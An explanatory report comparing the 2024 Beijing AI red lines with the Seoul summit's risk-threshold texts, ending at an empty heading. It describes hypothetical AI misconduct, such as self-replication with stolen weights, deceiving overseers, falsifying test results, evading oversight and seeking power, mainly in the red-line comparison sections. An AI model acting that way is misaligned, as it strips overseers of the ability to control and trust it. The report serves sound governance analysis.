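# The Beijing AI red lines and the Seoul summit's risk thresholds

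## What are the Beijing red lines and the Seoul texts?

The Beijing red lines are five limits on artificial intelligence that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024, after a two-day meeting in Beijing. Each covers something that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, gather undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers and regulators about any of the other four. On 21 and 22 May 2024, governments and companies at the AI Seoul Summit produced two texts about the same kind of danger. In one, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying "thresholds" at which the risks of the most advanced AI would be "severe". In the other, 16 AI companies promised to set their own thresholds, at which such risks would be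 "intolerable".

None of the three texts is legally binding. The first is a proposal by private individuals, the second is a statement of political intent, and the third is a set of voluntary promises.

### The scientists in Beijing

The red lines came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on what to do about the gravest risks of AI. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026): Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The first meeting took place near Oxford, just before the British government's AI summit. The scientists' statement from that meeting, which Russell's research centre, CHAI, published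 as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, already recommended "red lines" that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" if it crossed them, but did not yet include the list of five.

Meetings of this sort are called Track II diplomacy. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines it as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens or groups, and uses "track 1.5" for unofficial talks that include some government officials. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts IDAIS as Track II. (Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.) The label fits the drafting of the Beijing statement better than it fits the whole event.

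The organisers describe the meeting in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI on 10 and 11 March. The scientists spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and ended it with the consensus statement. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name or quote any of them. The Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks*, read the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement", which is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. Individuals signed the statement, and the Chinese government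 took on no obligation by sending officials to the meeting.

Those individuals included all four founders and Geoffrey Hinton, along with governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Guest and Williams also noticed some signatures from industry, which came from Chinese firms. Zhang Peng, the head of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed, as did ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta signed. At Seoul, by contrast, only one of the sixteen companies was Chinese.

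IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mainly addresses governments. It calls its five red lines a "non-exhaustive list" and presents them as a means of international coordination. It recommends that states register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and that domestic regulators adopt globally aligned rules against crossing the lines. Countries whose rules fail an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, and both developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Bengio told the Financial Times that governments around the world should impose these lines.

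The group has continued to refer to the list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a September 2024 meeting in Venice, called for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The group held further dialogues in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. The London dialogue was mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

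### The governments and companies in Seoul

The official process started at almost the same time as the scientists' one. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government brought ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration there. It acknowledged in general terms that advanced AI carries serious risks and that states should cooperate on them. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the participants also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI and decided to meet again about every six months.

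Seoul was the first of these follow-ups, a "mini summit" hosted jointly by Britain and South Korea. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this weakened what had made Bletchley distinctive. National leaders met by video on 21 May, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' session, as at Bletchley.

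Those two days produced several documents with similar names, and people mix them up regularly. Three of them matter here.

| Text | Date (2024) | Who agreed to it | What it contains on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (the Leaders' Declaration) | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Company Commitments) | 21 May | 16 companies at first, 20 since February 2025 | A promise by each company to set thresholds of intolerable risk |
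| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | A plan to identify thresholds of severe risk |

The Leaders' Declaration is the most prominent of the three and the least relevant. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders endorse cooperation between national AI safety institutes but only "note" the companies' promises, a minimal acknowledgment. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), technology companies affirm safety, innovation and inclusivity in general terms. The pledge is separate from the Company Commitments, though both date from the summit and come from companies.

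The confusion affects how people describe China's position. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British AI regulation, says China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration. But that was the leaders' text, and China had no seat at the leaders' session. China could have joined the Ministerial Statement but did not. The UK government, a host of the summit, reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that China took part in person and engaged in that day's discussions. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China was at the meetings but "not part of the agreements". Neither explained why China did not join.

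The ministers made modest commitments in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They mostly "recognize" and "acknowledge". They come closest to a firm commitment near the end, where they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The British press release described this as countries agreeing to develop "shared risk thresholds", but "shared" was the press office's word. The ministers did not promise to adopt a common set of thresholds or appoint anyone to check on progress.

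The companies promised more. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting out its risk thresholds, how it would test models against them, and what it would do when a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. They are expressly voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Bengio, who had signed in Beijing, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* but said regulation would have to accompany them.

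Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025. Three Chinese companies have therefore accepted a text on thresholds, but their government has not joined the one that ministers agreed in the same week as the original company commitments.

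### "Red line", "threshold", "severe", "intolerable"

In the Beijing sense, a red line is something an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as calling for "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action is required, such as tighter security, another round of testing or a halt.

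Thresholds come in two main kinds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, for instance give a novice real help in making a pathogen. A risk threshold describes how likely and how large a harm may be, for instance a given chance per year of a given number of deaths. The companies' text permits either kind, and most companies use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that capability is only a stand-in for risk, because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what defences they would meet.

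In practice, people do not consistently distinguish red lines from thresholds. Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, praised the Company Commitments on the day of their release for setting out "red lines" where AI would become too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". The condition about mitigation makes these thresholds rather than prohibitions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, likewise uses "red line" for a point that triggers a large response from developers or governments. Even the scientists' first statement comes close to this usage, because crossing its red lines would trigger a shutdown. The term "red lines" in a document about Seoul therefore does not necessarily mean a prohibition.

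Accounts of the summit often confuse "severe" with "intolerable". "Severe risk" is the Seoul term for the gravest dangers of frontier AI. The ministers give two examples: a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight. The companies leave each signatory to supply its own examples.

Only the companies' text uses the word "intolerable". Each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The word records a decision about a danger rather than its size, which "severe" describes. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, or guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against theft. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk.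 Suppose a model could guide an amateur through producing a nerve agent. That risk is severe, but if the company's safeguards bring the residual risk below its threshold, the risk counts as tolerable and the company may release the model. If they don't, the company has promised to hold the model back.

The company makes that decision. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but no outside body has to approve the result. The ministers used the word "severe" eight times and never used "intolerable". No government at Seoul undertook to decide what level of risk it would refuse to accept, although the British and Korean governments gave the word "intolerable" some official backing by announcing the companies' text, and the British press release repeated the phrase "deemed intolerable". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described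 a similar division of labour, in which companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models and countries would work out where risks become severe.

### Borrowed, diluted or ignored

The Beijing statement came ten weeks before the two Seoul texts, but Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, say that AI work on intolerable risks and red lines began with the Seoul texts. The Seoul texts might be related to the Beijing statement in three ways.

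The drafters of the Seoul texts may have taken ideas or phrases from the scientists' Beijing statement. Showing this would require wording too specific to be a coincidence, or evidence that a draft or a person carried material from one process to the other. Common subject matter would not be enough, since many people were worried about bioweapons and uncontrollable AI in early 2024.

The Seoul texts may instead have diluted the red lines by keeping the scientists' concerns but replacing a ban with a promise to manage the danger. Strictly speaking, the Seoul drafters could have diluted the red lines only if they had worked from them. In a looser sense, the texts would still be a dilution if they cover the same dangers with less force, whatever their source.

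If the Seoul drafters ignored the Beijing red lines, they worked from other materials, and any resemblance comes from sources that both groups had read. They could also have borrowed the red lines and diluted them. The answer could differ between the ministers and the companies, or from one red line to the next.

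## Which of the five red lines appear in the Seoul texts?

Nearly all the overlap between the Seoul texts and the Beijing red lines is in the two examples of severe risk in the ministers' statement: weapons in paragraph 1.3, and AI systems that evade human oversight in paragraph 1.4. The declaration and the annexed statement of intent on safety science, which the leaders agreed at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) the day before, name none of the five dangers. The phrase "red line" does not appear in any of these documents or in the companies' text, although the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines on AI risk".

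That leaves five short sentences from Beijing to compare with two long ones from Seoul, and a good deal turns on single words.

### Replication and self-improvement

Under the first red line, an AI system must not be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS counts both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a model that builds a better model without that approval and assistance crosses the line even if it never copies itself.

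Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul ministerial statement comes close to the red line on autonomous replication. It lists several ways a system might evade human oversight, including "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". This is the closest match between the two texts, and both contain the words "explicit human approval".

The endings differ, though. The scientists asked for approval and assistance, while the ministers asked for approval or permission, which mean nearly the same thing. A rule against driving without a licence and insurance requires the driver to have both, and on the same reading the Beijing line requires that a system need human help to copy itself, even where somebody has approved the copying. Neither group specified whose approval counts, though both presumably had the developer or a regulator in mind. If a criminal steals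 a model and tells it to spread across the internet by itself, a human has explicitly approved, so the Seoul wording, read literally, does not cover the case. The Beijing wording does, because the model can copy itself unaided.

It is harder to tell whether "adaptation" covers what the scientists meant by "improve". The ministers did not define the word. However, "autonomous replication and adaptation" was already a technical term in AI testing, usually shortened to ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from METR, call a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

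- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding (the software that lets a language model take actions) on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

So ARA does include self-improvement, as half of one item out of four. An Alignment Forum post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, gives a better idea of how much self-improvement is involved. Its author worked at ARC Evals, as METR was then called, and presents the post as a rough personal attempt at a definition. The system should adapt "through research and self-improvement", but only to mundane changes, such as a website closing or Google altering the captchas that keep bots out. Self-improvement in this sense is a means of keeping the copies running. The author suggests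 test tasks such as retraining a small language model to handle texts twice as long, or writing software around a model that raises its score on a maths benchmark. Both are in a "borderline" group, so a system could fail at one of them and still be capable of ARA.

Building a successor is even further from the definition of ARA. Kinniment and colleagues mention it once, as a reason to worry about ARA, saying that thousands or millions of copies might "possibly" do it if they had years to run. RepliBench, a set of 86 tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, measures only replication. Its four parts are obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights, copying them onto new computers and staying there for long periods. A government that relied on this benchmark to apply 1.4 would learn very little about self-improvement.

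"Adaptation" therefore probably covers the modest self-improvement that would help a runaway system survive, but probably not the building of successors. The gap matters most inside an AI company. A system that designed and trained its own replacement on the company's servers, with nobody approving the steps, would cross the Beijing line. But it would not have replicated in METR's sense, because it would not have earned money or installed itself anywhere. It would fall under 1.4 only if the ministers regarded this as evading human oversight, which would be a stretch if the engineers knew about it and let it run.

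The Beijing wording also has a weakness here, because the scientists did not specify how much a human would have to understand or contribute. An engineer who approves every change an AI system makes to its successor, without reading any of them, has given explicit approval and arguably some assistance.

The scientists forbid self-copying in its own right, whereas the ministers mention it as one way of evading oversight. METR's definition does not fit neatly into the ministers' category, because Kinniment and colleagues chose not to require that a system escape from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights, since the system would then already be outside the developer's control.

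### Weapons of mass destruction

The scientists wrote that AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The same sentence rules out violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but its grammar leaves unclear whether the violator would be the AI system or the actor. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a critique of the list by Zeng, Guan and colleagues in Beijing, interprets it as the actor, which is surely right because an AI system is not a party to a treaty.

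In 1.3, the ministers recognise a severe risk in a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, as well as "their means of delivery".

Both groups were worried about an AI system that helps someone make a nerve agent or a pathogen. "Substantially increase the ability" and "meaningfully assist" describe about the same amount of help, but the Beijing line is wider in two ways.

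The Beijing red line on weapons covers nuclear weapons, which the ministers left out. This is strange because in the next sentence of the same paragraph they affirm the importance of international law, including UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004). That resolution defines two terms the ministers use, "non-State actor" and "means of delivery", the second being missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain any of the three kinds. The ministers named only chemical and biological weapons and gave no reason. Some of their governments, including those of the United States, Britain, France and India, have nuclear weapons and may have preferred to keep the subject out of a text on AI. But this is speculation, and a text limited to non-state actors would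 not have affected their own arsenals. A simpler possibility is that an amateur with a chatbot would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, so lack of information is less of an obstacle than it is for biological weapons.

The Beijing line also covers states. It refers to "actors" of any sort, and its reference to the two conventions strengthens this reading, because treaties bind states. The risk that 1.3 describes is limited to non-state actors, which the resolution defines as people or bodies "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A government laboratory that used AI to design a new pathogen would therefore fall inside the Beijing line but outside 1.3. The ministers did affirm the importance of acting consistently with both conventions "in accordance with each state's obligations", but this restates existing duties and does not identify AI help for a state weapons programme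 as a severe risk. In its press release, the UK government used the looser phrase "malicious actors", which could include a hostile state, but it quoted the narrower phrase in its notes to editors.

The Seoul wording is broader in one respect, because 1.3 names acquisition and use. Taken by itself, the scientists' verb "design" would not cover a model that helped a terrorist group buy a toxin or disperse one it already had. But the Beijing line has a second clause, which covers violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Together the conventions forbid countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire these weapons, and the chemical convention also forbids their use, so a model that substantially helped someone do these things would arguably cross the Beijing line anyway. The second clause does not extend to nuclear weapons, so for those the Beijing line covers only design.

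### Deception and human oversight

The deception line is narrower than its heading suggests. It forbids any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able the system is to cross one of the other four lines. It does not cover a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund or one that writes propaganda.

The red line on deception is defined by reference to the other four, and its purpose is to protect the evidence needed to enforce them. If a model can hide its skill at cyberattacks from its testers, for example, they cannot enforce a ban on that skill.

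The Beijing red line on deception requires only that the system cause a misunderstanding, not that it intend to. By contrast, *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), a study of how AI models rank their values, uses a definition in which a system "deliberately misleads humans" about capabilities, intentions or actions in pursuit of its own goals. Applying that definition means establishing what the system was trying to do, which is difficult. A regulator applying the Beijing line would only have to show that the system's behavior repeatedly caused its designers to hold false beliefs.

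In 1.4, the ministers describe the danger as evading human oversight, and they list "manipulation and deception" as one way of doing so, along with getting round safeguards and replicating. This is broader than the Beijing line because it covers deception of anybody with an oversight role, about anything that bears on that role. An AI agent that hid from its operator what it had done with the company's money would come under 1.4, but it would cross the Beijing line only if the money had something to do with the other four dangers. A system that consistently misled its makers about its ability to copy itself or build weapons would almost by definition be evading their oversight, so the Seoul text covers essentially all of the Beijing deception line.

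Zeng and colleagues arrived at much the same arrangement. The first of the four red lines they propose is that AI must not be able to "bypass or mislead human oversight mechanisms", and they place the Beijing line on deception under it. They treat oversight as the foundation because people can enforce the other lines only if they know what their systems are doing.

The ministers also added the word "propensity", writing of a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. A capability is what a model can do if someone tries hard to get it to, and a propensity is what it tends to do when left to itself. Writing a convincing lie when a user asks for one shows a capability, while falsifying its own test results without being asked shows a propensity. The scientists wrote only of what a system should "be able to" do, so a system that could mislead its regulators would cross their line even if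 it had never done so. This standard is severe, because any model that can explain itself clearly and honestly can probably do so dishonestly too. The word "consistently" makes it somewhat less strict, since the system would have to succeed repeatedly against people who are checking.

For the ministers, either the capability or the propensity is enough to make the risk potentially severe, so 1.4 is on its face wider than the Beijing sentence. But 1.2 lists "capabilities, limitations and propensities" among the criteria that may go into an assessment. An assessor could therefore accept a system that is able to deceive but reliably does not, which the Beijing sentence does not allow.

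### Cyberattacks

The scientists say that no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses ...". Because this line is about autonomous attacks, it does not obviously cover a human hacker who uses AI to write malicious software and does the rest by hand. The weapons line, by contrast, is only about AI that helps people develop weapons.

The group's concerns have since moved towards the hackers. According to Tsinghua University, the declaration from the 2026 London dialogue warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would get access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The Beijing line would apply if such a person left a system to carry out the attack on its own, but not if the system only taught them how to carry it out.

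The Ministerial Statement does not mention cyberattacks by AI systems, and the word "cyber" does not occur in it in any form. The ministers do mention "malicious adversarial attacks" in 1.2, but these are attacks on an AI model, meant to break its safeguards. The Company Commitments from the AI Seoul Summit mention cybersecurity once, where the companies, as potential victims, promise to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights.

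The omission of cyberattacks is the most surprising, because governments had named the danger six months earlier. In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries at the AI Safety Summit (2023) said they were "especially concerned" about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about the amplification of disinformation. The UK government's press release at the time listed the same three concerns, with cybersecurity first. The Ministerial Statement agreed in Seoul kept biology and added chemistry, but dropped cyberattacks. Of the 27 countries that agreed it, all but Mexico and New Zealand had endorsed the Bletchley text.

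Brian Tse, the head of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, urged ministers at their session to reaffirm Bletchley's concerns about disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Expert opinion also gave them no reason to drop cybersecurity. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*, the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley grouped large-scale cybercrime with bioterrorism under malicious use. The 2026 edition again lists cyberattacks beside biological and chemical risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

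The ministers did not present the abilities in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 as a complete list. They wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by these abilities, and in their closing paragraphs they planned to "define frontier AI model or system capabilities that could pose severe risks", without limiting which ones. A later proposal for a cyberattack threshold would have fitted that plan. Even so, their choice of examples is most of the guidance the text gives anyone deciding what to work on first.

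The Seoul ministers were more specific about loss of control than the governments at Bletchley had been. In 2023 the governments had described this risk only as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", whereas the ministers named deception, safeguard circumvention and replication. However, the ministers no longer mentioned AI systems that hack.

### Power-seeking

The remaining red line is that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". It is the shortest of the five and the hardest to apply. The scientists did not explain what counts as power or when an increase in it is undue.

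They needed a qualifier like this because useful AI agents acquire resources all the time. An agent that manages a company's cloud computing account might rent more servers when demand rises. It then controls more resources than before, and nobody minds. The scientists were worried about an agent renting the same servers to make itself harder for its operators to shut down. The two cases differ only in purpose or authorisation.

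*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* defines power-seeking as "unauthorized expansion of its capabilities, resources, or control beyond its designed setting". This definition is easier to check than "unduly", because an investigator can look up what the operator had permitted. But it doesn't cover a kind of power-seeking that the vaguer word might, in which people willingly hand a persuasive system one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

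The Ministerial Statement does not list power or influence among its severe risks, so power-seeking is absent from the Seoul texts, though some of its usual methods are present. ARA as METR defines it involves earning money and buying computing power, which are modest forms of power, and a system seeking more would probably try to evade oversight at some point. Zeng and colleagues make a similar connection when they place power-seeking under their oversight line, reasoning that a requirement of human consent keeps final authority with people. They claim only that this "partially mitigates" the problem, and a system could still gain power openly, through popularity or its operators' dependence on it. If it did so without deceiving anyone or escaping anything, 1.4 would not apply.

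### Abilities, conduct and vague words

The lists are hard to match partly because the five Beijing lines forbid different kinds of things. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is "able to" do. The power-seeking line limits what a system does, so one with every skill needed to take over a company would still comply if it never tried. The weapons line limits the effect a system has on what other people can do.

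A system's abilities, its conduct and its effect on people call for different evidence. Testers can look for an ability before release by trying to bring it out. To assess conduct, they have to watch the system in use or estimate from its behaviour in tests how it is likely to act later. The effect on people depends on who they are. The same model might help a biology student get most of the way to making a pathogen but be of no help to an experienced weapons scientist.

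The organisers of the Beijing meeting blurred these distinctions within a week. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they wrote that the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of systems "that can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". That summary is much stricter than the sentence the scientists signed, because it would make it illegal to build a system that was merely capable of seeking power.

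Zeng and colleagues accept the list as a first step but object that it appears "somewhat ad hoc" and lacks a theory explaining why these five dangers belong on it. The criticism is partly fair, but there is some logic to banning conduct in some cases and abilities in others. Banning the ability to gain power outright would rule out almost any competent agent, so it makes sense to forbid the conduct instead. Outright bans on abilities are more plausible for cyberattacks and self-copying, where a single use could do great damage and be difficult to reverse.

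The World Economic Forum (2025) cites the Beijing statement but divides red lines into those on harmful uses by humans and those on harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The ministers' two paragraphs follow the same division. Paragraph 1.3 covers people who misuse a model to get weapons, and 1.4 covers a system that evades human oversight. Cyberattacks could have gone into either paragraph, since a hacker may direct the system or the system may act alone. The World Economic Forum includes breaking into computer systems among its examples of what red lines should forbid, along with self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction.

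The red lines also rely on vague qualifiers. Whether a model "substantially" increases someone's ability to design a weapon depends on what they could have done with a search engine and a textbook, and the scientists named no baseline. "Consistently" implies that fooling a regulator once is not enough to cross the line, though a dangerous system might only need to do it once. "Unduly" has no obvious unit of measurement. The scientists could have put a figure on "serious financial losses" but did not.

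They were aware of this, and in the same statement they called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. The work has gone slowly. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in Athens where 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from frontier AI companies and national safety institutes, discussed which AI risks the world should never permit. Well over a year after Beijing, they were still working on clear definitions and technical measurement, among other problems.

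The Seoul wording is no more exact. "Meaningfully assist", like "substantially increase", gives no baseline, and "severe" is undefined. But the vagueness does less harm in the Seoul text, because the ministers were only describing where to look for thresholds. The scientists meant their five sentences to be the red lines themselves, so a vague word in one of them leaves a gap in the prohibition.

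### The companies' text, and the five lines side by side

The 16 companies promised to test their models for "severe and novel threats", but each company can choose its own examples of such threats. The commitments don't mention biology, chemistry, replication or deception of overseers. The companies also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, but that concerns people using AI tools to deceive the public. A company could in principle choose all five of the Beijing dangers, or none of them, and still keep its promise.

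One clause slightly limits the companies' choice of thresholds, which "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The home governments of all the original signatories are parties to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so a company that set no limit on help with such weapons would struggle to claim alignment. The case for counting the Ministerial Statement as another such agreement is weak, because the ministers agreed their text a day after the companies had announced theirs, and it contains no thresholds, which leaves little for a company to align with. If it did count, it would bring in 1.3 and 1.4 for 15 of the 16 companies. The exception would be Zhipu AI, because China did not join the ministers.

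In the table below, a red line is "present" if the signatories named the danger about as broadly as the scientists did or more broadly, "partial" if they named only some of it, and "absent" if they did not name it.

| Beijing red line | Ministerial Statement | Company Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Partial (1.4): names replication; "adaptation" covers some self-improvement but probably not the building of successors | Absent |
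| Power-seeking | Absent | Absent |
| Assisting weapon development | Partial (1.3): chemical and biological weapons only, and non-state actors only | Absent, though thresholds should align with treaties |
| Cyberattacks | Absent | Absent; cybersecurity appears only as protection for model weights |
| Deception | Present (1.4): part of a broader concern with evading human oversight | Absent |

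## How does a red line work, and how does a threshold of intolerable risk work?

The Beijing scientists wanted governments to enforce the red lines through national law and limits on access to world markets. In Seoul, the companies promised to check their own models, and the ministers planned to identify the point at which risks become severe. Because these procedures differ, a model can pass one and fail another even when everyone agrees on how dangerous it is.

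### The Beijing enforcement plan

The plan that IDAIS published with the red lines starts by requiring developers to register above a certain level of computing power or capability. The scientists wanted registration "immediately", but proposed no figure for that level. Each government would then know about the most advanced AI on its territory and have "levers" to stop people from distributing or running dangerous models.

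The Beijing plan also has thresholds, but they only trigger registration. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends roughly the same role for thresholds based on computing power. Before training a model, a developer can forecast how much computing power it will need, but this is a very rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. The paper therefore recommends using these thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and never to decide whether a company may go ahead. By mid-2024 the EU had set such a threshold at 10^25 operations, and the United States had set one at 10^26 in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

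National regulators would make the red lines binding, and the international audit of each country's rules would stop countries from undercutting one another. The auditors would examine regulations rather than AI models, so the penalty for failing, loss of access to global markets, would fall on a whole country, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The scientists called for international institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" but did not specify those mechanisms, what a regulator should do to a developer that crosses a line, who would carry out the audit, or what a country that failed the audit could no longer sell.

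The threat would probably work on a small country whose AI companies depend on exports. It seems less likely to work on the United States or China, because everyone else would have to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies. It also puts little direct pressure on developers that never sell their systems, such as a government laboratory that builds one for its own use. For those systems, the plan relies on registration and national law.

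The scientists suggested that developers could meet their obligation to prove safety through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, which differ greatly in strength. Tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but testers who don't find one may have missed the right way to bring it out. A mathematical proof would settle the matter, but it is unclear whether anyone could produce one for a large neural network.

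The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), written a year later by Stuart Russell, a founder of IDAIS, and eight colleagues, fills in some of the gaps. They suggest that regulators might require a safety case before deployment, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. If the system crossed a line anyway, the developer could face fines or liability, and monitoring tools could shut the system down automatically. They also want compliance to go "well beyond simple output filters". Ideally a red line would be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere, but they concede that a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly.

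The scientists in Beijing set a target of spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, but they didn't tie it to penalties or registration, and they named nobody to check it. The rest of the plan partly depends on this spending, because regulators can't reasonably demand convincing proof until researchers have worked out how to produce it.

### What the companies promised

Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had policies of this general kind before the AI Seoul Summit. The first four of the eight commitments made there form a procedure for each company to follow:

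1. Assess the risks of a model throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close the model is to them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
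3. Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep the risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour and protecting its weights.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. The company goes on only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

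The word "threshold" has slightly different meanings in the second and fourth steps. In the second, it marks the point where a risk would be intolerable without mitigation. In the fourth, the risk that remains after mitigation has to stay below the same threshold. This makes sense if the threshold is a level of risk, since safeguards can lower a risk, but it makes less sense if the threshold is a capability. A model that can work out a recipe for a nerve agent still has that capability after the company puts a filter in front of it.

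*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, describes a way round this, in which a company sets its thresholds in pairs. If the model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a certain level of strength. For example, once a model helps novices get noticeably further with a laboratory task than a search engine does, the company might require its filters to withstand a month of attacks by professional testers. The companies' text permits such pairs because it allows thresholds based on "implemented safeguards". However, a pair keeps people safe only if somebody has worked out that safeguards of that strength reduce the risk enough.

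The remaining four commitments are about keeping this procedure going and letting others see it. Each company promised to invest in better assessment and mitigation (V), to assign staff and resources to the work (VI), and to publish how it is carrying out the commitments (VII). It may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which the company judges for itself. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

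Under commitment VIII, each company explains how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models, its safety framework and whether it follows that framework. A company that involved no outsiders could keep this commitment by publicly saying so.

### What the ministers planned

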